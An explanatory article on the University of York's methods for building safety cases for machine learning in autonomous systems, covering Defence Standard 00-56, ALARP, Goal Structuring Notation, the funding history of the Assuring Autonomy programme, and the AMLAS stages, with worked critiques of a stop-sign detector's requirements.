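# Safety assurance of machine learning in autonomous systems: the University of York's methods

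## Safety cases and why machine learning is hard to fit into them

Safety assurance is the branch of engineering that aims to show that a system is safe enough to use. In Britain, engineers commonly do this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Nuclear operators, railways, oil companies and the armed forces rely on safety cases. Machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following instructions a person wrote, is hard to fit into this practice. Researchers at the University of York have published methods for building safety cases for single learned components, in 2021, and for whole autonomous systems such as self-driving vehicles, in 2022.

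### The vocabulary of Defence Standard 00-56

A widely cited definition of the safety case comes from Defence Standard 00-56, the safety rules that the UK Ministry of Defence writes into its contracts. The eighth issue, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), also defines the terms on which that definition depends. A hazard is an "item, event, activity, or situation" that could kill or injure people, make them ill, or damage property or the environment. Risk is the "combination of the likelihood of harm and the severity of that harm". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, uses the example of a wet staircase in *ALARP "at a glance"* (2023). The water is the hazard, and the risk depends on how likely someone is to fall and how badly the fall would hurt them.

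A safety requirement, "once met, contributes to the safety" of a system or to the evidence that the system is safe. Examples are a speed limit on a vehicle and an obligation to test its brakes. The safety case is a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". That wording has barely changed since the fourth issue of the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), which required contractors to produce a safety case and maintain it for the life of the contract.

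The definition's references to application and environment matter a good deal for machine learning. The application and environment together make up the operating context, which is the tasks, surroundings and conditions in which the makers intend the system to work and for which they claim it is safe. A cart that is safe in a fenced warehouse may be unsafe on a street, even if the cart itself is unchanged.

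In 2007 the Ministry of Defence asked for argument and evidence in proportion to the potential risk, the complexity of the system and the unfamiliarity of the circumstances. It also wanted diverse evidence, so that an error in one item would not undermine the whole safety case. After delivery, contractors had to analyse data from use and act if the data refuted the safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, treat it as central that a safety case spans the system's whole life, from the start of development to decommissioning.

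### From a reactor fire to defence contracts

In 1957 one of the plutonium production piles at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, the fire led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a new inspectorate, which at first had no authority over Windscale itself. The UK Parliament's *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* consolidated the early law and barred everyone except the state's atomic energy authority from installing a reactor on an unlicensed site. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates the first adoption of safety cases to 1965.

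The preliminary safety report that precedes construction came later. In the early 1970s the inspectorate stopped construction of reactors at Hartlepool because one inspector disliked the boiler design, and the redesign took nearly 18 months. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the preliminary report arose from the electricity board's fear of more such demands halfway through building.

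Other industries adopted safety cases after disasters of their own. Habli and colleagues list the Piper Alpha platform explosion of 1988 for offshore oil and gas, and the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail accident of 1988 for the railways. High-rise housing adopted them most recently, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. In defence, the Ministry of Defence issued an interim version of 00-56 in April 1991 and replaced it in December 1996 with *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*. Safety cases have also failed, notably the one for a Royal Air Force Nimrod lost over Afghanistan in 2006.

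Goal-based regulation spread along with the safety case. It sets a goal and leaves the operator to choose the means and justify the choice, whereas prescriptive rules specify the means, such as the height of a handrail or the type of valve. *Regulatory reform*, an article by the consultancy Risktec, credits the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 with replacing a patchwork of prescriptive rules with broad goals, although the Act does not itself require a safety case. Habli and colleagues explain that developers and operators are best placed to find the means, and that prescriptive standards risk falling behind in industries that change fast. The drawback is that everyone has to exercise judgement, including inspectors, who can measure a handrail but cannot measure whether an argument is compelling.

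### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law treats a system as safe enough when its risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case which, according to HSE, concerned whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith described weighing the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. An owner may leave out a precaution only by showing that the money, time or trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

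In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company adopts a measure if its benefit B exceeds its cost C. ALARP requires the company to adopt the measure unless C is greater than k × B, where k is some number above 1. HSE lets k grow with the initial risk and offers no simple formula for it. A guard that costs £2 million and averts harm worth £1 million fails the ordinary test, but the law may still require it. HSE gives two extreme examples, in which spending £1 million is grossly disproportionate if it spares five workers bruised knees but clearly proportionate if it prevents an explosion that could kill 150 people.

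The Ministry of Defence sorts risks into bands. For broadly acceptable risks, following current codes and good practice can be enough. For tolerable risks, the ministry also expects further reductions until the cost of reducing the risk would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Intolerable risks must be reduced whatever the cost. Contractors supply analysis and evidence, but only the person whom the ministry holds accountable can judge a risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In its 2007 issue, the ministry counted lost military capability as a cost, so the cost of a safety feature that makes a weapon less effective includes that loss as well as the feature's price.

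Most ALARP decisions don't involve this calculation. Inspectors instead compare a company's precautions with recognised good practice. A new technology may have no recognised good practice of its own. HSE then expects the company to follow whatever good practice does apply, and then to weigh risk against sacrifice from first principles. Machine learning is in roughly that position. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) still describe it as a technology without established safety practice.

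### Reading a safety argument

Safety cases can be long, and when they are written in plain prose, readers easily lose track of which test supports which claim. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at York in the early 1990s, presents the argument as a diagram. The Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British community of engineers, maintains the rules in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The table shows an invented argument about a driverless warehouse cart beside a generalised version.

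| Element and shape | Argument for one cart | Argument pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal, the main claim (rectangle) | The cart is acceptably safe to operate in Hall 3 | {System} is acceptably safe to operate in {operating context} |
| Context (rounded box) | Hall 3 has a level floor, trained staff only and a speed limit of 1 metre per second | {Description of operating context} |
| Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument over each hazard on the list | Argument over each hazard on the list |
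| Assumption (oval with the letter A) | The list contains every credible hazard | The list contains every credible hazard |
| Sub-goal (rectangle) | The risk of the cart striking a person is ALARP | The risk from {hazard} is ALARP |
| Solution, a reference to evidence (circle) | Braking test report | {Evidence about this hazard} |

A reader starts at the top. The context limits the main claim, and everything beneath it, to Hall 3. The strategy explains how the main claim breaks down into smaller claims, one for each hazard. A full diagram would have a second branch for loads falling off the cart. Each branch ends in evidence. Solid-headed arrows run from a claim down to its support, and hollow-headed arrows point to context and assumptions. The rules forbid loops, so no claim can support itself.

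Suppose staff sometimes ride on the cart, and nobody listed a fall from it as a hazard. Even if every test report were flawless, the main claim would lack support because the assumption is false. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group says clearly that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true, but it does let other people see the reasoning and challenge it. The 2021 version of GSN also lets authors attach a confidence argument, a side argument for why a particular step or piece of evidence deserves trust, and has symbols for recording counter-arguments.

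The right-hand column is an argument pattern, which is a reusable safety argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. Curly brackets mark the blanks, and a solid ball on an arrow in the diagram means that the author should repeat the branch, here once per hazard. Authors normally have to fill every blank before they deliver the argument. The working group also wants each pattern to include notes on its intent, when it applies and what work remains after someone has used it. The notes matter because, as Paterson and colleagues warn, reusing an argument inappropriately can have dangerous results. For example, a pattern written for carts in closed halls would read just as well if someone filled it in for a cart on a public pavement.

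### What changes when the program learns

York's work on learned components mostly concerns supervised learning. Developers collect n examples, each pairing an input x, such as a photograph, with a correct answer or label y, such as "stop sign". They suppose that some unknown function f gives the right label for every input, and they look for a function h that approximates it. To find h they choose a loss function, which measures how far its answers fall from the labels, and a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to reduce the average loss:

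(1/n) × Σ loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A low value means only that h fits the examples. The aim is for h to generalise, which means also giving good answers for inputs not among the examples.

Conventional software starts from a written specification. An engineer can trace a requirement such as "Apply the brakes within 0.2 seconds of a signal from the bumper" to lines of code and to tests, and a reviewer can ask whether 0.2 seconds is right. Nobody knows how to write a comparable requirement for recognizing a stop sign from its pixels, which is largely why developers use machine learning for such tasks. Paterson and colleagues write that representative data sets typically replace the detailed specification. A gap in the data is then a gap in the specification. If the data include no signs half covered in snow, a reviewer can easily overlook the omission because there is no written specification in which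 to notice a missing clause.

Average loss is also a poor substitute for a safety requirement, because the harm from a mistake depends on the vehicle and the road, and the loss formula includes neither. Paterson and colleagues describe ways a road-sign detector could fail. It could miss a stop sign, which may send the car into a junction at speed. It could recognise a sign correctly but put it in the wrong place, and the car may then brake hard on a motorway for a sign that applied only to the exit. It could also confuse 30 mph with 60 mph. A detector could therefore score very well on average and still make the few errors that kill people.

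Exhaustive testing is impossible. One frame of high-definition video holds 1,920 × 1,080 × 3 = 6,220,800 colour values. If each value can take 256 levels, the number of possible frames has about 15 million digits. Nearly all of those frames are noise, but even the real road scenes, with every combination of light, weather, dirt and angle, are far too many to list. Ordinary programs can also have enormous input spaces, but a tester can use the specification and the code to sort inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, and then try a few from each group. The tester has much less reason to trust any such grouping for a learned function.

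The remaining option is sampling, which requires many test cases when failures are rare. If a detector handles n independent test cases without a mistake, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a million therefore takes roughly three million cases without a mistake. This limit applies only to conditions like those sampled, and the operating context may well include others.

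Inspection is also less useful for machine learning than for ordinary code. The Ministry of Defence uses the term "design integrity" for how far a design, including its software, is free from flaws that could contribute to hazards. A reviewer can look for such flaws in ordinary code line by line, but a trained neural network is mostly a very long list of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. Habli and colleagues give this lack of transparency as one reason AI strains established safety practice, even where a human supervises the AI.

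Suppose the warehouse cart gets a camera and a learned detector of people. The GSN diagram hardly changes. The sub-goal about striking a person now rests partly on a claim that the detector finds people in time, and a circle below that claim contains test results. The arrow between them is hard to justify, because someone has to argue that the data, training and tests are enough for Hall 3. AMLAS, York's method for learned components, divides that argument into stages.

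## The York programme and its funding, 2016 to 2026

AMLAS and York's later methods came from a programme that began in 2018 with funding mostly from Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British engineering-safety charity with roots in shipping. The charity owns Lloyd's Register Group, a company dating from the 18th century that gives independent assurance and advice to operators of ships, energy plants and transport systems.

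### The 2016 foresight review

In March 2016 Lloyd's Register Foundation brought engineers, lawyers, ethicists and business people to London for a two-day workshop on robotics and autonomous systems. It wanted to know how such machines could make people safer and where its funding would make a difference. It published the findings that October in its *Foresight review of robotics and autonomous systems*, whose principal authors included David Lane, a roboticist at Heriot-Watt University.

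Certifiers usually test a system against a specification, but Lane and his co-authors saw that a component that keeps learning during use may learn something that undermines the measures certifiers used to judge it safe. Developers can avoid this by training the component beforehand and switching learning off before testing and use, although they then lose some of the technology's potential. Even then, a robot in an unpredictable environment may meet situations that nobody tested. Lane and his co-authors had no solution to this and asked for a more detailed investigation. They expected assurance processes for learning systems to emerge in five to ten years, between 2021 and 2026. AMLAS appeared in 2021.

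Most of the recommendations concerned assurance, which Lane and his co-authors described as a "white space" where the Foundation could add something. They also recommended work on open data, cybersecurity, and public trust and skills.

### The Assuring Autonomy International Programme

Lloyd's Register Foundation often funds work on the subjects of its reviews. It supported three international nanotechnology consortia after a 2014 review, and set up a £10 million programme with the engineering firm Arup after one on resilience in 2015. For robotics it chose the University of York, which announced the £12 million Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP) in November 2017 (University of York, 2017). The Foundation would provide £10 million and the university £2 million. The programme would start in January 2018 and run for an initial five years.

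York justified the programme by citing the foresight review, which it said had identified assurance and regulation as "one of the biggest obstacles" to gaining the benefits of robotics. The phrase became "the biggest obstacle" in the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Safe, assured and regulated robotics and autonomous systems*. The review's recommendations better support the milder wording, since they do not rank assurance above security or public trust.

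This was a large commitment for Lloyd's Register Foundation. Its new grant commitments across all subjects totalled £7.7 million in 2019 and £23.9 million the year before, according to its *Annual Review 18 19* (2019).

John McDermid, a York professor of software and systems safety, became the programme's director. He had worked on learned control systems since the early 2000s, including neural networks for Rolls-Royce engines and adaptive flight control for NASA. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *AAIP Programme Overview* (2018), a set of slides from the first year, divides the work into four strands:

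- support for demonstrator projects, which tried out assurance on real prototypes and deployments
- basic research, for example on deep learning and on safety cases that change while a system is in use
- training for professionals
- help for an international community of developers and regulators

The programme officially launched in July 2018 and invited bids for awards of up to £500,000 the next day. It eventually funded 26 demonstrators.

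### A survey of the machine-learning lifecycle

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) surveyed the methods then available for producing evidence that a learned component was safe. York needed to know what evidence a safety argument could use before it could tell engineers how to make one. Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson worked at York. Rob Ashmore worked at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, so UK defence had a part in the research almost from the start.

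The survey covers four stages, from collecting data to using the finished model. Ashmore and his co-authors list the properties, or "desiderata", that the output of each stage should have if people are to rely on it.

| Stage | Output | Desired properties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data management | Data for training and testing | Relevant, complete, balanced, accurate |
| Model learning | A trained model | Performant, robust, reusable, interpretable |
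| Model verification | Evidence about whether the model meets its requirements | Comprehensive, contextually relevant, comprehensible |
| Model deployment | The model at work inside a larger system | Fit for purpose, tolerated, adaptable |

For the warehouse cart's detector of people, relevant data would show people in halls like Hall 3, not pedestrians on a high street. Complete data would also cover awkward cases, such as someone crouching behind a pallet. Balance concerns the number of examples of each case. A set with 10,000 people standing and three crouching includes both cases, but a model could fail to detect the crouching people and still have a very low average error. Accurate data have correct measurements and labels.

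A performant model does well on measures that matter to the system around it, and a robust one still does well when its inputs differ from the training data, for example because the camera lens is dirty. A model is interpretable if people can analyse why it gave a particular answer, and reusable if all or part of it can be used in another system. Reusability is less obviously connected with safety. Reuse saves work, but it can also carry a fault from one system to the next.

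Comprehensive verification must cover all the requirements and operating conditions. Tests are contextually relevant if they correspond to something meaningful in the real world. For example, an engineer learns more about how the detector will perform in Hall 3 by testing it in dim light than by testing it on images with arbitrary changes to the pixels. The results must also be comprehensible to the people who use them, including regulators.

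In deployment, "tolerated" means that the rest of the system can cope with the model's mistakes. For example, the cart might have a bumper switch that stops it when the camera misses someone. Tolerance matters because it is very hard to show by sampling that a model alone almost never fails. "Adaptable" means that operators can update the component after it enters service.

These properties are headings for evidence, with no set thresholds. An engineer who reads that data should be complete still has to decide, and justify, how many examples of crouching people are enough for Hall 3. Ashmore and colleagues also identify open challenges at each stage, where existing methods fall short. AMLAS later adopted the four data properties, and developers who follow it turn them into specific requirements.

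### The Body of Knowledge

The programme's researchers put their practical advice into a free online library, the Body of Knowledge. All four strands of the programme were supposed to contribute to it or use it. The first guidance came out in April 2020. That month, the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Practical guidance available in the AAIP Body of Knowledge* (2020) described the library as the "central pillar" of the programme's work and a complement to formal standards.

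The library follows the safety engineering of a whole system, whereas the survey follows the life of a model. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Body of Knowledge* lists the library's numbered entries. Entry 1.1 covers identifying hazards, including defining the operating environment (1.1.2) and operating scenarios (1.1.3). Entry 1.2 covers hazardous behaviour by the system. The cart's engineers could use these entries to describe Hall 3, write down scenarios such as a person stepping out from a blind corner, and then identify which of the cart's actions would be dangerous in each.

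A library like this helps an engineer who already knows which task comes next, but it helps less with combining the results into one argument. York's later methods focus more on that argument. AMLAS came out ten months after the first library entries, and SACE, which covers whole systems, followed in August 2022.

### A new centre, a building and a doctoral school

The programme lasted a year longer than York had first announced. The University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme* dates it from 2018 to 2023 and still gives its budget as £12 million. In April 2024 the university and the Foundation launched a successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA). The University of York's *£10 million pound Centre dedicated to safety assurance of AI and autonomy* describes it as a neutral and independent body that will publish free guidance and work directly with industry and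 regulators.

According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Report and financial statements 30 June 2024* (2024), the Foundation's first grant paid for new knowledge and frameworks built on it, while the second is for applying those frameworks to real technology and improving skills. York named three research priorities for the Centre: assurance after deployment, autonomy designed around people, and better-informed governance.

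Doctoral training expanded at the same time. SAINTS, a doctoral centre that studies how to keep AI-based autonomous systems safe throughout their working lives, took its first 12 students in September 2024. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funder, supports it. The University of York's *Sociology to play lead role in multidisciplinary centre for doctoral training* describes a plan to recruit 60 researchers, 12 a year for five years, in computer science, philosophy, sociology, law and economics. The philanthropists Irwin and Joan Jacobs gave £2 million for scholarships.

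The Centre works from the Institute for Safe Autonomy, a research building on the university's Campus East. The institute has its own director and a wider remit than safety cases, and its facilities include a quantum laser laboratory. York first announced it in July 2019 as a £35 million facility, but two versions of a July 2021 news item give different costs. The University of York's *New director for £45m robotics research centre at York* (2021) says the institute will open later that year, while the University of York's *New director for £15m robotics research centre at York* (2021) dates the official opening to 2023. The versions share a date and most of their text, so the university probably revised one of them later. The three costs cannot be reconciled and may well cover different things.

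### Adding up the money

The published sums overlap, and adding them all together would count some money twice.

| What the sum is for | Published sum | Source of the money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAIP, 2018 to 2023 | £12 million | £10 million from the Foundation, £2 million from York |
| CfAA, from 2024 | £10 million | The Foundation and York, in unclear shares |
| The Foundation's grant to York, 2017 to 2028 | £13.9 million | The Foundation |
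| SAINTS, from 2024 | £16.2 million | UKRI, with an unclear share from others |
| Jacobs scholarships | £2 million | Irwin and Joan Jacobs |
| Institute for Safe Autonomy | £15 million, £35 million or £45 million | Unclear |

The figure of £13.9 million comes from Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*, which also describes the Centre as a £10 million partnership. The Foundation probably did not provide all of that £10 million. If it paid its 2017 pledge of £10 million to the AAIP in full, only £3.9 million of the £13.9 million remains for the Centre. The other £6.1 million would have to come from York or from donors, and the Jacobs gift could account for £2 million of it. This split is only arithmetic, though, and the Foundation may have paid less than it pledged.

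On the headline figures, funding for the AAIP and the Centre totals £22 million over about eleven years, of which the Foundation's share is about 63%. This excludes the SAINTS money, which the Foundation counts as "leverage", meaning money that York attracted from elsewhere with the Foundation's support.

### What a maritime charity wants from the work

The Foundation's legal purpose is to secure high technical standards that improve the safety of life and property "at sea, on land and in the air", and to advance public education. Its strategy for 2024 to 2029 has a priority area for maritime safety, but Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Report and financial statements 30 June 2025* (2025) places the Centre under infrastructure, with the objective that people use new technologies safely and "without causing harm elsewhere".

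The shipping industry still benefits from the programme. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, has been drafting a safety code for autonomous ships. When people across the industry worried that the draft was not ready, Lloyd's Register Foundation commissioned experts from the Centre to quickly review its wording for gaps. The Foundation reported in 2024 that their findings helped show that the code needed more work. This is the funder's own account of its influence, but it does show that York gives the charity access to experts who can find gaps in draft rules for new kinds of machines.

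The charity also has a commercial connection to the subject. Part of its income comes from the profits of Lloyd's Register Group, which sells assurance and would gain from accepted ways of assuring autonomous ships. Lane and his co-authors warned in 2016 that robots able to certify equipment themselves could disrupt that business. But York's guidance is free, so the company's competitors can use it too. One of them, the Norwegian firm DNV, has a partnership with the Centre. DNV's *New partnership significant step towards safety assurance in Maritime Autonomy* says the partnership will support two SAINTS students.

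### Leadership and remit in 2026

The leadership has changed little. In August 2026, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Our team* still listed McDermid as director, more than eight years after he took charge of the AAIP. Ibrahim Habli directs research and also heads SAINTS. Ana MacIntosh, who ran the AAIP's delivery, is responsible for strategy, finance and partnerships. Simon Burton, who previously worked at Mercedes and Bosch, leads the business side and international standards work on AI in road vehicles. This continuity helps explain why the York methods fit together closely. It also means that people who helped write the methods produced much of the published judgement about them.

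The programme's subject matter has widened more than its leadership has changed. The 2016 review was about robots, and the AAIP mostly studied systems built for one job. McDermid then served as a senior adviser on the international scientific report on advanced AI prepared for the Seoul summit of May 2024, and in April 2025 the Centre won a grant to study frontier AI in self-driving vehicles. A year later the university advertised for a researcher on general-purpose models, which it calls foundation models, in healthcare and transport. According to the University of York's *Safe AI Foundation Models* (2026), the post will build on the BIG Argument. The older work continues, and in July 2026 the Centre was also recruiting for a post on AI and autonomous systems in cars, healthcare, shipping and rail, according to the University of York's *Research Associate/Research Fellow in Safe AI Systems*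 (2026). The Foundation's current grant runs until 2028.

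## AMLAS, 2021: from system hazards to requirements and data

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method for building a safety case for one learned component. Colin Paterson first presented the process at a workshop in New York in February 2020. York published the full guidance a year later, after experts from industry and universities had reviewed it, according to the University of York's *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021). The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* gives 2022 as the launch year, but the guidance is dated February 2021.

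### Scope and structure

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers only a single ML component, meaning a trained model and the hardware and software it runs on. It is mainly for offline supervised learning, in which training finishes before the model goes into use. Paterson and colleagues add that they have in mind traditional models, such as image classifiers, not large language models.

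In 2021 Hawkins and colleagues thought the guidance might also help with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. York researchers later decided that reinforcement learning needed its own version. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) keeps the six stages but replaces the data sets with plans for training and testing, because the program gathers its experience by acting, often in a simulator. Any simulator used must be accurate and complete, as a data set would have to be.

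AMLAS has six stages and 17 activities. The 2025 journal version has 18, because it splits deployment into four activities instead of three. The last activity in each stage is to fill in that stage's argument pattern.

| Stage | Activities in 2021 | Main claim of the argument pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Scoping | 2 | The component satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment |
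| 2. Requirements | 3 | The model satisfies those requirements as developed |
| 3. Data | 4 | The data for developing and verifying the model are sufficient |
| 4. Model learning | 3 | The development of the model is sufficient |
| 5. Verification | 2 | The model satisfies a particular ML safety requirement |
| 6. Deployment | 3 | The component satisfies its safety requirements once it is part of the system |

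The patterns connect into one argument. The stage 1 claim rests on two branches, one about developing the component and one about deploying it. The development branch leads to stage 2, where engineers argue that they have translated the component's requirements properly and that the model satisfies the translated requirements. Test results from stage 5 support the claim about the model. The arguments about data and training attach at the side as confidence arguments, because good data and careful training are reasons to trust a model but do not prove that it is safe.

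Engineers carry out the stages alongside development and may repeat them. If a detector fails in some conditions during the stage 5 tests, the team may have to collect more data, retrain the model or reconsider the requirements.

### Stage 1: requirements on the component

Safety engineers work out which safety requirements the component must meet, using the system's safety requirements and descriptions of the operating environment, the system and the component's role in it. The component's requirements do not yet include any learning technique or metric, so they would apply equally to a component programmed by hand.

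The rest of the system affects how well the component must perform. If a radar also detects obstacles, a camera-based detector may not need to be as reliable. A human supervisor can also lower the requirements, although Hawkins and colleagues want engineers to allow for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. In cancer screening, for example, the requirements on a model depend on how closely an independent clinician checks its output.

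Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented example, a detector that finds stop signs in video from a self-driving car. They first ask how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They then divide that number by the number of stop signs the car meets in 1,000 miles to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. They give no figures, but if the limit were one miss per 1,000 miles and the car met 200 signs in that distance, the chance of missing a sign could be at most 1 in 200.

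The camera records each sign in many frames, so the car's decision software has many chances to notice it. How many detections the software needs depends on the frame rate and on its own rules. The car also has to detect the sign early enough to stop comfortably, which depends on its top speed and on its brakes in bad conditions. False detections and misplaced signs matter as well, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. Paterson and colleagues arrive at these requirements:

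- The detector finds any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames where a stop sign is within 80 metres.
- The probability that it reports a stop sign where there is none is below 1% in each frame.
- It places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

They describe the reasoning behind these numbers but do not show the calculations. An earlier paper by York and the engineering firm Bosch, *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, is more explicit about its numbers and shows why a reviewer would want to see the calculations. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) required a car to identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. They assumed that comfortable braking on a damp road slows a car by roughly 20 km/h every second, and said that a car travelling at 60 km/h would need around 50 metres to stop.

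By ordinary mechanics, though, such a car would stop in three seconds and 25 metres. The other 25 metres would give it another second and a half at full speed. That could be a sensible allowance for deciding to brake, but Gauerhof and colleagues do not mention one. The discrepancy is on the safe side here, but might not be in another project. They also required the detector to place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position, and justified this only by calling it a sufficient margin.

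The limit on false detections is also hard to judge without knowing how the decision software works. Bosch's camera recorded 30 frames a second, so a 1% chance of a false detection in each frame means an average of 18 a minute. If the errors were scattered at random, the car could ignore nearly all of them by waiting for several detections in a row. But waiting would not help if an advertising board that looks like a stop sign fooled the detector in every frame as the car approached.

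### The assumption that the system requirements are correct

AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given. The stage 1 pattern explicitly assumes that the system safety process has correctly identified the requirements that apply to the component. Hawkins and colleagues expect the evidence for this to be in the safety case for the whole system, which is the subject of SACE, rather than in the component's safety case.

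The conclusion of an AMLAS safety case therefore depends on the system's hazard analysis. If the people analysing the car's hazards considered only fixed signs, a detector that failed to detect a stop sign held up by a road worker could pass all six stages.

Paterson and colleagues describe a similar case in medicine, in which deploying a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed hazardous conditions that nobody had identified during design. In one, the system classified the tissue correctly but marked too little of it on the tissue map. The discovery led to a re-evaluation of the original hazard analysis.

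Hawkins and colleagues do provide some protection against this. They require a detailed safety analysis of the model's outputs, and anyone who finds a new kind of failure must report it to the people assessing the whole system. Developers must also record any assumptions they discover about the system or its environment. These steps can expose a missing requirement if it shows up in the model's behaviour, but they are less likely to expose a hazard that nobody thought to look for. A reader who has only the component's safety case also cannot tell whether the system analysis was any good.

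### Stage 2: requirements a model can be tested against

In stage 2, engineers restate the component's requirements as ML safety requirements, which concern measurable properties of a model. Hawkins and colleagues point out that engineers generally cannot measure risk directly from a model, so they have to choose measurable stand-ins for it.

The ML safety requirements must cover at least performance and robustness, two of the model properties in the 2019 survey. Robustness here includes coping with changes in the surroundings, such as a flooded road, and with faults in the system, such as a failed sensor. Requirements about security or interpretability count as ML safety requirements only if they affect safety.

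An object detector usually reports its findings by drawing a rectangular box around each object. To score a box, testers compare it with the true box and calculate the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = area where the boxes overlap / total area the boxes cover

Suppose the true box is 100 pixels square and the detector draws one of the same size, 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes overlap in 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. Testers pick a threshold, often 0.5, and count a box as correct if its IoU is at least that high.

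They can then calculate precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of the real signs in the images that it finds. The detector also gives each box a confidence score. If engineers accept boxes with lower scores, recall rises, but precision usually falls because more of the boxes are wrong. Average precision (AP) summarises the whole trade-off as the area under a curve of precision p against recall r:

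AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all the kinds of object the detector looks for. When stop signs are the only kind, mAP and AP are the same.

Paterson and colleagues set the performance requirement as an mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs. Their robustness requirement is that the detector meets this figure across the following conditions:

| Condition | Levels |
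| --- | --- |
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

The next activity is to validate the ML safety requirements by checking that a model that met them would give the system the safety it needs. Experts can review the documents, or engineers can simulate a system that meets the requirements and observe the results. The completed pattern contains two claims: that the ML safety requirements are a valid development of the component's requirements, and that the model satisfies them.

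### Testing the stop-sign translation

Paterson and colleagues choose mAP because it combines recall, precision and location in one number. They acknowledge that engineers still have to show that a detector with an mAP of 0.90 meets the three requirements from stage 1. Simple calculations, not in their paper, suggest that such a detector might meet none of them.

A detector can pass the AP threshold without meeting the component requirement to detect stop signs in 95% of the frames that contain one. For example, a detector that finds them in 90% of those frames and never makes a false detection has a precision of 1 up to a recall of 0.90 and zero beyond that, so its AP is exactly 0.90 and it passes. Raising the AP threshold to 0.95 would guarantee that the detector could reach 95% recall at some confidence score, but perhaps only with an unacceptable number of false detections.

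The false-detection requirement has a different problem. Precision depends on how many frames in the test contain no sign. Suppose a detector finds the sign in 950 of 1,000 frames that contain one, and makes a false detection in 1% of empty frames. With 1,000 empty frames in the test, it makes 10 false detections and its precision is 99%. With 100,000 empty frames, the same detector makes 1,000 false detections and its precision is 49%. A team could raise its mAP just by testing on fewer stretches of road without stop signs.

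Position is harder still, because IoU compares boxes in pixels and the requirement is in metres. If the car judges a sign's distance from its apparent size, a box 10% too small in each direction makes a sign 80 metres away seem about 89 metres away. That error of about 9 metres is far more than 1.2 metres, yet the box can have an IoU of 0.81 and count as correct. A car that also measured distance another way, such as by radar, might avoid the error.

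Paterson and colleagues recognise the mismatch and propose to calculate distances from the development images. However, they say this check shows that an IoU that violates the mAP requirement also violates the distance requirement. This would show that the mAP requirement is no stricter than necessary. A safety argument needs the converse, that any detector that violates the distance requirement also violates the mAP requirement.

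The most serious problem comes from pooling frames. A car travelling at 30 mph takes about six seconds to cover 80 metres, so a camera recording 30 frames a second captures each sign about 180 times. Suppose a test drive passes 100 signs and produces 18,000 frames. The table compares two detectors that never make a false detection.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signs seen in every frame | 0 | 95 |
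| Signs missed in 9 of 180 frames | 100 | 0 |
| Signs never seen | 0 | 5 |
| Correct frames | 17,100 of 18,000 | 17,100 of 18,000 |
| Share of frames correct | 95% | 95% |

A car with detector A would probably stop at every sign. A car with detector B would drive past 1 sign in 20, ten times the limit of 1 in 200 in the earlier example. Both detectors have an AP of 0.95 and easily pass the mAP requirement. Detector B's behaviour is realistic, since a faded sign or one behind a branch is likely to be hard to detect in frame after frame.

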